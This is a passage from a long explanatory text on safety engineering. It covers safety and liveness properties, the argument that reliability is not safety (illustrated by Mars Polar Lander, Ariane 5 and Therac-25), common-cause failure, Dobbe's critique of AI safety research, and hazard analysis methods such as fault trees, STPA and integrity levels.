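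The proof also depends on how finely the model divides events into steps. In the table, stopping is one step, but a real train applies its brakes first and comes to rest later. Splitting the step in two adds a state in which the brakes are on and the train is still rolling. B is false in this state, and the controller can open the doors. The proof then fails, as it should, because a train built to this design could open its doors while slowing down. To fix the design, the controller must also require the train to be at rest before the doors open.

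### A train that never moves

Suppose a controller takes no steps. The train stays in its initial state forever, with its doors closed, so the invariant always holds. The controller satisfies this property even though it never carries a passenger. Lamport, in *Session 9 Liveness*, a lesson from an online course, notes that mutual exclusion is trivial in the same way if no process ever enters its critical section.

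A careless engineer can produce such a controller by accident. If a mistake in the model made the condition for departing impossible to meet, the proof about the doors would still succeed. In his textbook, Lamport recommends a simple test for this, which is to use the invariant checker to see whether "the train never moves" is an invariant. If it isn't, the train can at least move. He remarks that most people, himself included, spend too little time on such checks.

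A fuller remedy is to demand a liveness property as well, such as "the doors eventually open". Alpern and Schneider define P as a liveness property if

∀α: ∃β: αβ ∈ P

where α is any finite sequence of states and β an infinite one. Whatever has happened so far, some continuation would still satisfy the property. If the doors have stayed closed for a million steps, they may yet open on the next. Alpern and Schneider quote Cicero in a footnote: "While there's life there's hope." Nobody can therefore show that an execution violates a liveness property by observing a finite part of it, although someone who knows the program may be able to prove that the good event will never come.

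A passenger would rather have a deadline than a promise that the doors will eventually open. "The doors open within ten seconds of the train stopping at a platform" is a safety property, although it may look like a stricter liveness property. To state it, the model needs a clock among its variables. If the train stops when the clock reads 100 seconds and the doors are still closed at 111, the controller has missed the deadline, and opening them later can't change that. Lamport likewise classifies "this happens in less than a billion years" as a safety property, because a record of the first billion years would show whether it happened in time.

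So a controller that does nothing can still violate some safety properties. If it leaves the train standing at a platform with its doors closed, it violates the ten-second rule once more than ten seconds have passed.

This assumes that the clock keeps running whatever the controller does. In Lamport's method, an engineer describes a controller that acts within ten seconds by writing a rule that the clock may not pass ten seconds until the controller has acted. If a mistake elsewhere in the model prevents the doors from opening, the clock stops at ten seconds, so the controller never misses its deadline. Lamport concedes that most people find the idea of a program constraining time mind-boggling. He advises checking that the clock in such a model can always reach any later time.

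Even if deadlines are safety properties, Lamport sees value in proving that something happens "eventually", which could mean in a billion years. He says a proof with a time limit is harder and often not worth the effort. Working out why the doors must eventually open also helps an engineer judge whether they will open soon enough, and doors that never open can't meet a ten-second deadline.

### Every property combines the two

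Many requirements are neither pure safety nor pure liveness properties. One example, adapted from *A Lattice-Theoretic Characterization of Safety and Liveness* (Manolios and Trefler, 2003), is the requirement that the train's doors are closed at the start and open at some later time. It is not a safety property, because an execution in which the doors stay closed forever violates it, even though at every point the doors could still open. It is not a liveness property either, because if the doors are open at the start, nothing that happens later can satisfy it.

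Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, so an execution satisfies the original property exactly when it satisfies both parts. They proved this by treating executions as points in a topological space, where two executions are close if they agree for a long time before they diverge. In this space, the safety properties are the closed sets, and the liveness properties are the dense sets, which come arbitrarily close to every point.

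Manolios and Trefler give a shorter version of the argument. Take any property P, and let cl(P), the closure of P, be the set of executions that never pass a point of no repair. At every moment in such an execution, some continuation would still satisfy P. The two parts are

safety part: cl(P)

liveness part: L = P ∪ ¬cl(P)

where ¬cl(P) is the set of all executions outside cl(P).

The closure cl(P) is a safety property because any execution outside it has, by definition, passed a point after which P can no longer be satisfied, and every continuation from that point is also outside the closure. L is a liveness property because every finite sequence of states has a continuation in L. If some continuation satisfies P, that continuation is in L. If none does, every continuation is outside the closure and therefore in L. Every execution in P is in both cl(P) and L, and any execution in both must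 be in P because the only other members of L are outside cl(P).

In the door example, the closure is "the doors are closed at the start", because the doors may still open after any beginning in which they start closed. L contains the executions in which the doors start closed and open later, and those in which they start open. These are the executions in which the doors are open at some time, so the theorem divides the requirement into the same two parts that a person would.

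The split is useful because the two parts need different kinds of proof. *Recognizing safety and liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1987) showed this for the large class of properties that a certain kind of simple machine can recognise. An argument from invariants, like the one about A and B, is enough for a safety property. A liveness property also needs a quantity that keeps falling and cannot fall forever. For example, to prove that a train reaches the next platform, an engineer might show that every step reduces the number of whole metres left to travel.

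### Memory safety and type safety

Programmers often call a programming language "safe", usually meaning that it guarantees one of two safety properties. A program is memory-safe if it never reads or writes memory it isn't allowed to access, such as the space beyond the end of a list or a block it has already released. It is type-safe if it never applies an operation to the wrong kind of value, for instance by using a station's name as a speed. In both cases, the bad event is a single step that an observer could identify.

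The proofs also resemble the one about the train. To show that a language is type-safe, its designers typically prove that if a program obeys the language's rules, every value still has a suitable type after each step. Lamport includes similar statements, such as "the speed is a number", in nearly all his inductive invariants, because without them he could deduce nothing about the next state.

These guarantees do not rule out opening the doors at the wrong time. A type-safe, memory-safe controller can send the command "open" while the vehicle is at full speed, because "open" is a valid value. But the proof about the doors depends on memory safety, because it assumes that only the five steps in the table can change the three variables. In a language without memory safety, a fault in the code for the passenger display might overwrite the variable for the brakes, which would be a sixth kind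 of step that the proof does not cover.

Some languages prevent forbidden memory accesses by checking every access as the program runs and halting the program before it breaks the rule. This preserves memory safety even if it halts the train's controller at a bad time.

### Probability, severity and the missing passenger

*Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop, found no single concise definition of safety among the participating researchers. In one group of meanings they discussed, which is close to Alpern and Schneider's, a system is safe if it stays within a set of safe states. For example, a small drone is safe in this sense if it never hits the ceiling. These meanings are precise but leave out much of what engineers mean by risk.

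Lamport's theory of safety properties does not include probability. Suppose one controller opens the doors of a moving train once in a trillion journeys, and another does so on every journey. Neither satisfies the property that the doors never open while the train is moving, and the theory does not otherwise distinguish them, although the first would meet almost any threshold for acceptable risk. Lamport states that his theory is not meant for the average behavior of programs. It treats a program's random choice just like a choice by the user.

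The definition also does not distinguish violations by severity. Serving two customers in the wrong order and dropping a passenger onto the track both violate safety properties. A safety property doesn't have to forbid anything harmful. For example, "the doors never open" is a safety property because a single opening violates it permanently, but a train that satisfied it would trap its passengers in a fire.

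A proof also cannot rule out a harm that nobody listed. The first hazard Thomas identified for the train was that its doors might close on someone in the doorway. The model above has no variable for a person in the doorway, so it cannot represent this event. Its controller may close the doors at any time, and the proof remains correct even if they close on a passenger. To exclude this hazard, an engineer would have to think of it, add the variable and write another property.

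Alpern and Schneider acknowledged a related difficulty at the end of their paper. They wrote that it seemed naive to hope for a proof that their general definitions were correct, because "'good things' and 'bad things' are not well-defined concepts". They took some reassurance from how neatly the definitions matched the closed and dense sets of topology, but an engineer can't get the same reassurance about a list of bad events for a particular train. Lamport makes a similar point about models in general. He says that whether a model means what its author wants it to mean is an important question but not a formal one, because nobody can formally define what people want.

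## Why is a reliable system not always a safe one?

The train controller in the proof could close its doors on a passenger without violating any property its designers had written down. Reliability, the probability of working without failure, has a similar limitation because engineers usually count failures against the specification. If the specification leaves out a danger, a system can injure people without the injuries counting as failures.

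Leveson (2011) argues in *Engineering a Safer World* that high reliability is neither sufficient nor necessary for safety. She rejects the common assumption that a system will have no accidents if nothing in it fails, because a system can meet all its requirements and still cause harm. A system can also fail often without hurting anyone. In *Communications of the ACM*, she gives the example of a gun that works equally well in an empty desert and a crowded shopping mall but is safe to fire only in the desert.

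Leveson accepts that the assumption suited older electromechanical machines, whose designers could predict how the parts would interact. Three well-known accidents with computer-controlled machines test her thesis. Two destroyed spacecraft or rockets but injured nobody, so they count as harm only under definitions that include property damage.

### Mars Polar Lander

NASA's Mars Polar Lander reached Mars on 3 December 1999, and nobody heard from it again. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which managed the mission, appointed a review board, whose findings are in JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000). The board had little doubt that the software had switched off the engines too early, though it could not rule out other causes because the lander sent no data during its descent.

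Each of the lander's three legs had a magnetic sensor to detect contact with the ground. The engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of touchdown, or the lander might tip over. The software therefore read each sensor 100 times a second and recorded a touchdown for a leg after two positive readings in a row. The legs unfolded at a height of about 1,500 metres, and in tests the jolt usually produced a false signal. Any false signal of 20 milliseconds or more would cover two readings. Engineers unfolded the legs of a similar lander twice, and each time at least one leg gave a signal of 25 milliseconds or more.

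The software was designed to start acting on the touchdown data at 40 metres. It first checked for sensors stuck in the "on" position, but the jolt had passed and the sensors read normally. The stored value still indicated touchdown, so the software cut the engines. The lander, already descending at 13 metres per second, would have hit the ground at about 22. It should have landed at 2.4, according to the board's chair, Casani (2000), in *Testimony Before the House Science Committee*.

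Leveson calls this a component interaction accident. In her account, the legs and the software both met their requirements, but the designers had overlooked how the two would interact. The board's evidence shows, however, that the requirements for the whole spacecraft did forbid the software to use touchdown data until the lander was close to the ground, partly to guard against false signals. Somebody left out that restriction when writing the software specification from these requirements. The software therefore met its own specification but violated the spacecraft's requirements. Casani told Congress that the software "was not properly implemented".

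Even on Casani's reading, a high reliability score for the software would not have protected the lander. Engineers wrote their tests from the software specification, so they never tested the requirement it omitted. They had also seen the false signals in a leg test in June 1997, two weeks before they reviewed the touchdown code, but the engineer responsible for the sensors did not attend the review. Before the landing, a team of JPL experts listed a premature touchdown signal among the things that could go wrong, but the contractor's description of the software reassured them. According to JPL, the flaw was found only after the loss, when an engineer testing the next lander pressed the touchdown button too soon and let go, and the engines later cut out anyway. Adding one line of code to reset the stored value was enough to fix it.

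A precaution against another kind of failure had helped to create the problem. The software did not need the sensors at 1,500 metres, but sudden changes in processor load had caused trouble on earlier missions, so the requirements specified that it should start reading the sensors early to keep the load constant.

### Ariane 5

Ariane 5 was lost because of software that had worked well on an earlier rocket, Ariane 4. It carried two identical navigation units, one active and one on standby, with almost the same design and software as Ariane 4's. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the explosion to a part of that software that was useful only before lift-off. On Ariane 4, this part kept running for a while after lift-off so that the launch team could restart the countdown quickly if it stopped in its last seconds. The team used this feature once, in 1989.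 Ariane 5 didn't need it, but the engineers kept it, presumably because they thought it unwise to change software that worked.

About 37 seconds after the start of the flight sequence, the program tried to convert a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed into a format with a maximum value of 32,767. The number was too big because Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4. Engineers had found seven variables that could cause this kind of error but protected only four, to limit the processor's workload. They had reasoned that the other three would stay small enough. Nobody seems to have checked this against Ariane 5's trajectory, which the project partners had agreed to leave out of the unit's specification.

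The specification required the unit to shut down its processor after any such error. The standby unit did so first, and the active one followed within a fraction of a second. The rocket's main computer then read the active unit's error message as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go. The rocket veered, broke up and exploded.

The navigation unit was not reliable in these conditions, because it would have failed on every flight along that trajectory. Reliability is the probability that a system works as required under stated conditions, and Ariane 4's good record applied only to Ariane 4's conditions. The case therefore shows mainly that a record of reliability may be worthless after a change of use. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board made the same point when it criticised the assumption that previous use on Ariane 4 had validated the unit.

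In both losses, the vehicle as a whole failed at its job, so they show only that parts which meet their specifications can form an unsafe system. Leveson has a simpler example of a whole system that is reliable but unsafe. A chemical plant may meet its production targets every day for years while leaking poison into the neighbourhood.

### Therac-25

The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine, gave massive overdoses to six people between June 1985 and January 1987, causing deaths and serious injuries (Leveson and Turner, 1993, *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*). Leveson writes in *Medical Devices* that there was never an official investigation, so accounts of the machine's development rest on public documents and are incomplete.

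The machine could treat patients with a weak electron beam or with X-rays, which it made from a much more intense electron beam. In lecture slides, Feitelson attributes the accidents to race conditions in the code that read the operator's input. A race condition is a fault whose effect depends on the exact timing of events, so the same keystrokes could be harmless one day and dangerous another.

An earlier model, the Therac-20, contained the software error implicated in two of the Therac-25 deaths, at Tyler, Texas. According to *The Therac-25 Incidents*, the Therac-20 also had hardware interlocks, which limited the consequences of the error. The designers of the Therac-25 left out the interlocks and relied on the computer alone, as Hackaday's *Killed by a Machine* (2015) explains. Comparing the two machines is close to an experiment that removes the protection and keeps the fault, although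 they differed in other ways too. The interlocks had also hidden the fault, so the Therac-20's safe record was poor evidence that the software was sound.

The Therac-20 supports the second half of Leveson's thesis, that a system can be safe without being reliable. But it was safe from this error only because its interlocks worked. Its designers could tolerate an unreliable program because the interlocks protecting the patient were more dependable. High reliability may therefore be unnecessary in any given component, but a machine that can kill usually needs at least one highly reliable component.

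A person can provide the same kind of protection by being unreliable, in the usual sense of not following instructions. Leveson notes that operators have often prevented accidents by ignoring a procedure that did not suit the circumstances. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, by contrast, the operators followed their training, and this contributed to the accident.

The overdoses might not have looked alarming as a failure rate. There were 11 machines, according to Feitelson's slides. If each had treated ten patients a day on 400 working days, they would have given 44,000 treatments. Six overdoses would then be about one in 7,000 treatments, so the machines would have worked properly more than 99.98 per cent of the time, which would be a good record for a ticket machine.

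The Therac-25 accidents are unusual among software accidents because the code itself contained mistakes. Leveson and Turner write that most software accidents come from errors in the requirements, for instance when designers leave out a condition that will occur in use. Ariane 5's designers left out such a condition.

### When the two goals conflict

A change that makes a system more reliable can also make it more dangerous. Leveson gives the example of a stronger pressure tank, which bursts less often but at a higher pressure, so the damage may be worse. If a new tank bursts a tenth as often as the old one but kills twenty times as many people each time, it is more reliable and causes twice as many deaths. Making a system safer can also make it less reliable. The devices that keep a nuclear bomb from going off by accident also make it less likely to go off when its owners want it to.

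Shutdown systems show the conflict most clearly. A chemical reactor might have two shutdown channels, each with its own pressure sensor and its own means of cutting the heating. Each channel has a 0.001 probability of failing to respond when the pressure becomes dangerous, an event engineers call a demand. In any month, each channel also has a 0.01 probability of tripping falsely and staying tripped until the next monthly inspection. For now, we assume that the channels fail independently.

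If either channel can stop the reactor, the system misses a demand only when both channels miss it:

0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001

But a false trip in either channel stops production:

1 − 0.99² = 0.0199

If both channels must agree to stop the reactor, the system misses a demand whenever either channel misses it, but a false stop happens only if both channels trip falsely in the same month. The table also includes a three-channel design in which any two channels can stop the reactor.

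| Design | Probability of missing a demand | Probability of a false stop in a month |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 0.1% | 1% |
| Two channels, either can stop the reactor | 0.0001% (one in a million) | About 2% |
| Two channels, both must agree | About 0.2% | 0.01% |
| Three channels, any two must agree | About 0.0003% | About 0.03% |

With the same two channels, the design that lets either one stop production misses about 1/2,000 as many demands as the design that needs both to agree, but it halts production falsely about 200 times as often. If a missed demand could kill people and a false stop only costs money, the first design is much safer, though it produces chemicals less reliably. The third channel makes this conflict far less severe, but the company has to buy and maintain it.

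William Mostia, a process-safety engineer, describes the same trade-off in *Process Automation Reliability vs. Safety*. He notes that designers who let either of two channels stop a plant are putting safety before production. But he thinks frequent false trips are often a sign of poor design rather than an unavoidable result of making a plant safe.

Whether a missed signal or a false one is more dangerous depends on the machine. On Mars Polar Lander, a touchdown signal from any one of the three legs could stop the engines. This made the software less likely to miss a real touchdown, after which the lander might have tipped over, but it also meant that a false signal from any one leg could end the mission.

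### When both channels miss for the same reason

The one-in-a-million figure holds only if the channels fail independently. In practice, both sensors may be attached to the same pipe, which can clog, or one technician may have set both incorrectly. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when a single problem like these makes both channels fail.

Suppose that 5 per cent of each channel's missed demands have a cause that affects the other channel too. The remaining 95 per cent are still independent. When either channel can stop the reactor, the probability of missing a demand is now

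0.05 × 0.001 + (0.95 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.00005 + 0.0000009 ≈ 0.00005

This is about 5 in 100,000, roughly 50 times the earlier figure, and shared causes account for about 98 per cent of it. Adding more channels of the same kind would hardly help, because a shared cause would make even ten of them miss the same demand. Reducing the shared portion from 5 per cent to 1 per cent would make the system almost five times less likely to miss a demand.

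The error that destroyed Ariane 5 affected both navigation units because they ran the same software on the same trajectory, so the second unit offered no protection. Each unit was designed to shut down after an error. This made sense for a random hardware fault, since the other unit would probably still be healthy. The inquiry board observed that in this case the rule switched off two healthy units.

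Avižienis, Laprie and Randell, in *Fundamental Concepts of Dependability*, give the general rule. Identical channels can protect a system against physical faults, on the assumption that hardware components fail independently. They don't protect it against a design fault that the same conditions always bring out, and for that the channels need separate designs. The idea is older than electronics. The paper quotes Dionysius Lardner, who wrote in 1834 about Charles Babbage's calculating machine that separate computers are a better check on each other if they use different methods. (Computers in 1834 were people.)

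### Is safety a kind of reliability?

Avižienis, Laprie and Randell are among the computer scientists who treat safety, reliability and availability as aspects of one quality, dependability. They define safety as the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment, and measure it as "reliability with respect to catastrophic failures". An engineer measures reliability by how long a system runs before its first failure of any kind, and safety by how long it runs before its first catastrophic failure, counting harmless failures as if they were correct service.

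Suppose a train's door controller leaves the doors shut at a platform once a month on average, and opens them at full speed once in 10,000 years. If failures occur at random and at constant rates, the probabilities for one year are

no failure of any kind: e^(−12) ≈ 0.000006

no catastrophic failure: e^(−1/10,000) ≈ 0.9999

The controller is very unreliable but, by this measure, quite safe. The school therefore agrees with Leveson that a system can be safe without being reliable. But a year without any failures is also a year without catastrophic ones, so the probability of avoiding catastrophic failures can never be lower than the probability of avoiding all failures. A perfectly reliable system would be perfectly safe, which contradicts Leveson's other claim, that a system can be reliable without being safe.

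Much of this disagreement is about the word "failure". Leveson and Thomas judge failure by the written specification, while Avižienis and colleagues judge it by what the system is for, so the same accident can count as a failure under one definition but not the other.

| Case | Failure to meet the written specification? | Failure to do what the system is for? |
|---|---|---|
| Mars Polar Lander's touchdown software | No by the software's specification, yes by the spacecraft's | Yes |
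| Ariane 5's navigation units shutting down | No | Yes |
| Therac-25's software | Yes | Yes |
| A productive chemical plant that leaks poison | No, if the specification covers only production | Yes, if its purpose includes sparing the neighbours |

The dispute is partly about terminology, because both sides can accept every fact in the table. They would also agree that the lander's software needed the missing requirement and that a second identical unit could not have saved Ariane 5. Avižienis and colleagues even list availability and safety among the qualities that can conflict.

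There is still disagreement about how much a measured reliability figure can show. Engineers can count broken sensors and estimate how often the next one will break. But a figure built from component records will leave out accidents like the lander's, because nobody can count failures to meet a requirement that no one has thought of. Leveson says that probabilistic assessments had ruled out nearly every accident she has studied. Her sample shows that such assessments can be badly wrong, but not how often, because it leaves out the systems that engineers assessed correctly and that never had an accident.

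The measure also ignores danger that does no damage. Avižienis and colleagues specify that their "safe" state means free from catastrophic damage, "not from danger". By that measure, the Jubilee line train that ran with ten doorways open was safe all the way to the next station, although an engineer looking for hazards would have wanted to stop it at once.

### Reliable plants and injured workers

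Engineers who maintain factories object to Leveson's thesis on the more practical ground that reliable plants tend to have fewer injuries. In Accendo Reliability's *Is There Really a Direct Correlation Between Reliability & Safety?*, an engineer with more than 35 years in the field concedes that a reliable operation can be unsafe and a safe one unreliable, but maintains that reliability makes an operation safer. A plant that runs steadily has fewer stops, restarts and surprises, so its workers less often have to fix something in a hurry. He cites twelve years of data from the Arnold Engineering Development Complex, an American aerospace test centre, where injury rates fell along with maintenance backlogs and unplanned downtime.

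Reliability can reduce accidents on average even though some reliable systems are dangerous. This is compatible with Leveson's claim that reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. Similarly, smoking is neither necessary nor sufficient for lung cancer, but it makes lung cancer much more likely.

Mostia argues that "the more reliable a facility is, the safer it is", because more reliable equipment places fewer demands on the shutdown system. For example, if the reactor above has ten demands a year and its shutdown system misses 5 in 100,000 of them, it will miss one about once in 2,000 years. If more reliable pumps and valves reduce the demands to one a year, the interval becomes 20,000 years, with no change to the shutdown system.

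The factory data are weaker evidence than the arithmetic. The Accendo article acknowledges that they show a correlation, not a cause, and good managers may reduce both breakdowns and injuries. Injury rates also mostly reflect common accidents to workers, such as cuts and falls. Mostia separates these from releases of dangerous material, which are rare, and a plant's record on falls may be a poor guide to its chance of an explosion. Greater reliability also prevents only accidents that begin with a breakdown, so more reliable legs or engines would not have saved Mars Polar Lander.

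### Dobbe's charge against AI safety research

Roel Dobbe, a researcher at Delft University of Technology, has applied Leveson's thesis to artificial intelligence. His chapter *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) discusses software that predicts where crimes will occur. Engineers may remove a bias from its predictions, but the harm continues if the police who use it still make more arrests in certain neighbourhoods. Retraining the model on those arrest records may then bring the bias back.

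Dobbe (2025) argues in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, a response to the *International AI Safety Report*, that the field mistakes the reliability of models for safety. As evidence, he quotes the report's statement that no current method can reliably prevent even overtly unsafe actions. He objects that this statement is about models and their reliability, while safety depends on the whole system in which people use a model. A pilot can fly safely even when an AI model's weather forecast is wrong, because pilots get new measurements and train for sudden changes. But a facial recognition system that works perfectly can help its operator persecute a minority.

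The charge reads too much into that passage. A method that reliably prevented unsafe actions would make dangerous failures rare, and Avižienis and colleagues would call that an improvement in safety. Dobbe also acknowledges that the report recommends approaches from system safety, though he thinks they deserve more prominence.

There is also a good reason to work on the model itself. When a pilot stands between a forecast and an aircraft, the forecast may be wrong without doing harm. When a model sends commands straight to a machine, there may be nobody to catch a mistake. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, distinguish reliability from safety much as Leveson does, but they note that where every failure is catastrophic, the two need no different statistical reasoning. The closer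 a model's job comes to that condition, the less it matters which word researchers use. (Their own method assumes that each task begins in a fresh session, so it does not cover a model that carries out a long chain of dependent actions.)

Many products can also rely on the same model, so a single fault in it can cause failures in all of them. Suppose a company uses a second copy of a model to check the first, and each misses a dangerous request with probability 0.001. If their mistakes were independent, both would miss one request in a million. If the copies make the same mistakes, the pair misses one in a thousand, as a single model would, and the checker adds no protection, just as Ariane 5's second navigation unit added none. Fixing the model would reduce the risk in every product that relies on it, including those whose designers had added no other protection.

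This answers the criticism that researchers are working on the wrong thing, but they still can't call a model safe just because its error rate is low. The same error rate could be tolerable in a forecast that a pilot checks and intolerable in a program that controls a radiation beam. Facial recognition remains Dobbe's best example because the harm there doesn't come from errors, and a more accurate system would find more of the people its operator wanted to persecute.

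## How do engineers reduce risk and argue that enough has been done?

Engineers usually start from the harm they want to prevent and work back to the system that could cause it, because a system with a low error rate can still be unsafe. The US military's safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, divides this work into eight steps, and *Introduction to safety engineering* (Sojka, 2024), a university course, presents them as a general model. Engineers write down how they will manage safety, identify the hazards, rate each one by severity and probability, list possible controls, put some of them in place and verify that they work. An official then accepts the remaining risk, and the engineers monitor the system until it is retired.

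The early steps matter most because changing a design costs little while it exists only on paper. Leveson's *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering* (2003) cites an estimate that designers make 70 to 90 per cent of the decisions that affect safety in the first stages of a project. It also describes four American Atlas F missiles that blew up in their silos within 18 months of entering service. The designers had chosen one silo's elevator counterweights for lifting a fuelled missile to the surface to fire it, without considering that crews would also have to lower a fuelled missile after a drill. The first time a crew tried, the missile fell the last five feet, and the explosion widened the silo from 40 feet to about 100.

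### The order of controls

MIL-STD-882E ranks controls by how effective they are likely to be. Engineers should first try to eliminate the hazard by choosing a different design. If they can't, they should change the design to make harm less likely or less severe. The next options are added safety devices, then warnings, and finally signs, procedures, training and protective equipment.

Train doors may close on a passenger. A motor too weak to hurt anyone eliminates this hazard, while soft rubber edges only make an injury milder. A light beam across the doorway that makes the doors reopen when someone blocks it is an added device, a chime is a warning, and a notice telling people to stand clear comes last.

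Controls near the bottom of the list depend on more things going right at the moment of danger. The beam has to work, and someone has to read the notice and obey it. Sojka points out that the top two kinds add no equipment, so they don't make the system more complicated. When the Jubilee line operator bypassed the door interlock at Finchley Road, no alarm sounded, and the only protection left was the chance that he would notice the open doors himself.

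To verify the light beam, engineers would test whether the doors reopen for a child's arm as well as an adult's body, and whether dirt on the lens could stop the doors from closing.

Monitoring is easy to neglect once a system seems to work. Leveson says the managers of the American Titan rocket cut back their safety work during operations, and that their risk analysis covered only problems from earlier launches. It rated errors in the software's constants as low risk because none had caused trouble before. In 1999, such an error helped put an $800 million satellite into a useless orbit.

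### Searching forwards and backwards

Engineers can look for hazards and their causes by starting from a broken part and asking what follows, or by starting from an accident and asking what could lead to it. The best-known method of the first kind is failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), which dates from a US military procedure of 1949. Analysts list every component, the ways it can fail, the likely causes of each failure, and the effects on nearby parts and the whole system. *Traditional Hazard Analysis*, a set of MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides, gives the example of a crane whose hoist motor stops because its brushes are worn. The hoist can no longer lift, but a brake holds the load still.

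For the train, one row might cover a broken speed sensor cable. The sensor reads zero, the controller treats the train as stopped, and the doors may open if a passenger presses the button. The method is good at finding parts whose failure alone could cause an accident. But it considers failures one at a time and covers harmless ones as thoroughly as dangerous ones, so the worksheets can run to thousands of pages.

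Fault tree analysis, which Bell Labs developed in 1961 for the Minuteman missile, works backwards from an unwanted event to its possible causes. The analyst writes the event at the top and joins the causes with AND where all of them must occur, or with OR where any one is enough.

Suppose the unwanted event is a train's doors opening while it is moving. The train has a door controller and a separate relay that cuts power to the door motors above walking pace. The doors open only if the controller sends "open" AND the relay fails. The controller sends "open" if its speed sensor reads zero AND a passenger presses the button, OR if an electrical fault produces the command. The probabilities below are invented.

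| Event | Probability per journey |
|---|---|
| A: the speed sensor reads zero while the train is moving | 1 in 10,000 |
| B: a passenger presses the door button while the train is moving | 1 in 10 |
| C: an electrical fault produces an "open" command | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| D: the relay fails to cut the power | 1 in 1,000 |

If the events are independent, the analyst multiplies probabilities at each AND. At each OR, adding them is accurate enough when the events are rare:

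P = (A × B + C) × D = (0.00001 + 0.000001) × 0.001 = 0.000000011

The doors open in motion on about one journey in 91 million. The tree also shows the minimal cut sets, which are the combinations of events just enough to cause the accident. Here they are {A, B, D} and {C, D}. The relay is in both, so making it ten times more dependable would make the accident ten times rarer, while eliminating the electrical fault would make the accident only about 9 per cent less likely.

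Now suppose the relay gets its speed reading from the same sensor as the controller. When the sensor reads zero, the relay leaves the power on, so A and B are enough to open the doors. This happens on about one journey in 100,000, roughly 900 times as often as before. An analyst who overlooks this common cause will still calculate one in 91 million. MIT OpenCourseWare lists such oversights among the method's weaknesses.

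A fault tree can also omit a way the system could fail. The same slides show part of a 1983 fault tree for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, which leaves out the possibility that a warning appears on the screen but the controller never sees it.

### Asking what each command could do

In Leveson's method, system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), analysts start from losses and hazards, then look for dangerous commands instead of broken parts. They draw the control loop and ask what would happen to each command in four cases: the controller withholds it, sends it, sends it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or lets it last too long or stop too soon. For each dangerous case, they ask why the controller might do this and write requirements to prevent it. An analysis of the command "close" might begin like this.

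| How the command goes wrong | Dangerous case | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld | The train is about to leave with its doors open | Close the doors before departure |
| Sent | Someone is in the doorway | Do not close on a person |
| Sent | Passengers are escaping from a fire | Keep the doors open during an evacuation |
| Wrong time or order | The doors start to close after the train has moved off | Do not release the brakes until the doors are closed |
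| Lasts too long | The motor keeps pushing against a trapped arm | Stop and reopen on contact |
| Stops too soon | The doors stop with a gap wide enough to fall through | Keep closing until a sensor confirms that the doors are shut |

In the second row's case, a small child can stand below the light beam if it crosses the doorway at an adult's waist. The sensor correctly reports an unbroken beam, the controller's model shows the doorway as clear, and the doors close on the child, even though no component has failed. An STPA analyst has to ask how the model could show a clear doorway when someone is there, which leads naturally to the height of the beam.

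The fault tree above could not have revealed this because it covered a different accident. An analyst could draw another tree for doors closing on a passenger and include a box for children below the beam. But the boxes in a fault tree usually contain failures, and an analyst looking for failures has little reason to think of a beam that works perfectly.

Engineers using STPA would probably also find the shared speed sensor, as one reason the controller and the relay might both be wrong. STPA would not show that sharing the sensor makes the accident 900 times as likely. The table also doesn't show which of its six rows to deal with first.

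Two airliner accidents show why analysts consider both the danger of sending a command and the danger of withholding it. Thrust reversers redirect an aircraft's engine thrust to slow it on the runway. In 1991, one deployed in flight on a Lauda Air Boeing 767 over Thailand, and all 223 people on board died. Boeing then added locks that keep the reversers shut unless the landing gear is in its on-ground position. At Warsaw in 1993, another airliner landed in a crosswind with one wheel touching first, and its wheels then skidded on a film of water. According to MIT OpenCourseWare, its computer would not allow reverse thrust without enough weight on both main legs of the landing gear and enough wheel speed. The pilots needed to brake and could not override it. A fault tree of sensor failures would have missed the Warsaw accident, because the sensors had not failed.

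Leveson reports that her group has found the new approach more effective, cheaper and easier to use than the older techniques, though she is assessing her own invention. The two methods have different enough strengths that a team with time for both would learn from each.

### Integrity levels

Once engineers choose to rely on a protective function, such as the relay, they have to decide how dependable it must be. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic protection systems, has four safety integrity levels, and Sojka gives the limits for each. The middle column applies to functions that have to act no more than about once a year, and the right-hand column to those that act more often or continuously.

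| Level | Probability of a dangerous failure when needed | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

In continuous operation, a level 1 system may fail dangerously at most about once in ten years, and a level 4 system about once in 10,000 years. The chemical reactor's two-channel shutdown system, which missed about 5 demands in 100,000 when failures from shared causes were included, would have a low enough failure probability for level 4. One channel alone, missing one demand in 1,000, would qualify only for level 2.

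These numbers make sense for a relay, which wears out, but software doesn't wear out. *Assurance of System Safety* (Gleirscher and Kugele, 2019) distinguishes random faults, which come from ageing or electrical interference, from systematic faults, which come from mistakes in development. On the usual view, software behaves randomly only if its inputs or hardware do. So for software, under the standard, the level determines how carefully developers must work. Even level 1 requires documented and repeatable methods, thorough checking and an independent assessment. Higher levels require more, and developers should be able to name the requirement behind every line of code.

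Careful work should lead to fewer mistakes, but nobody can calculate a failure rate from a list of methods. A team can follow all the rules for level 4 without having measured whether its system fails dangerously only once in 10,000 years. Gleirscher and Kugele surveyed two decades of research on standard designs and arguments for safety-critical systems and found a lack of work on how much these designs and arguments improve claims of safety.

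An integrity level also doesn't measure dangers outside the function it applies to, so a level 4 relay would not protect the child below the beam.

### Cars without drivers

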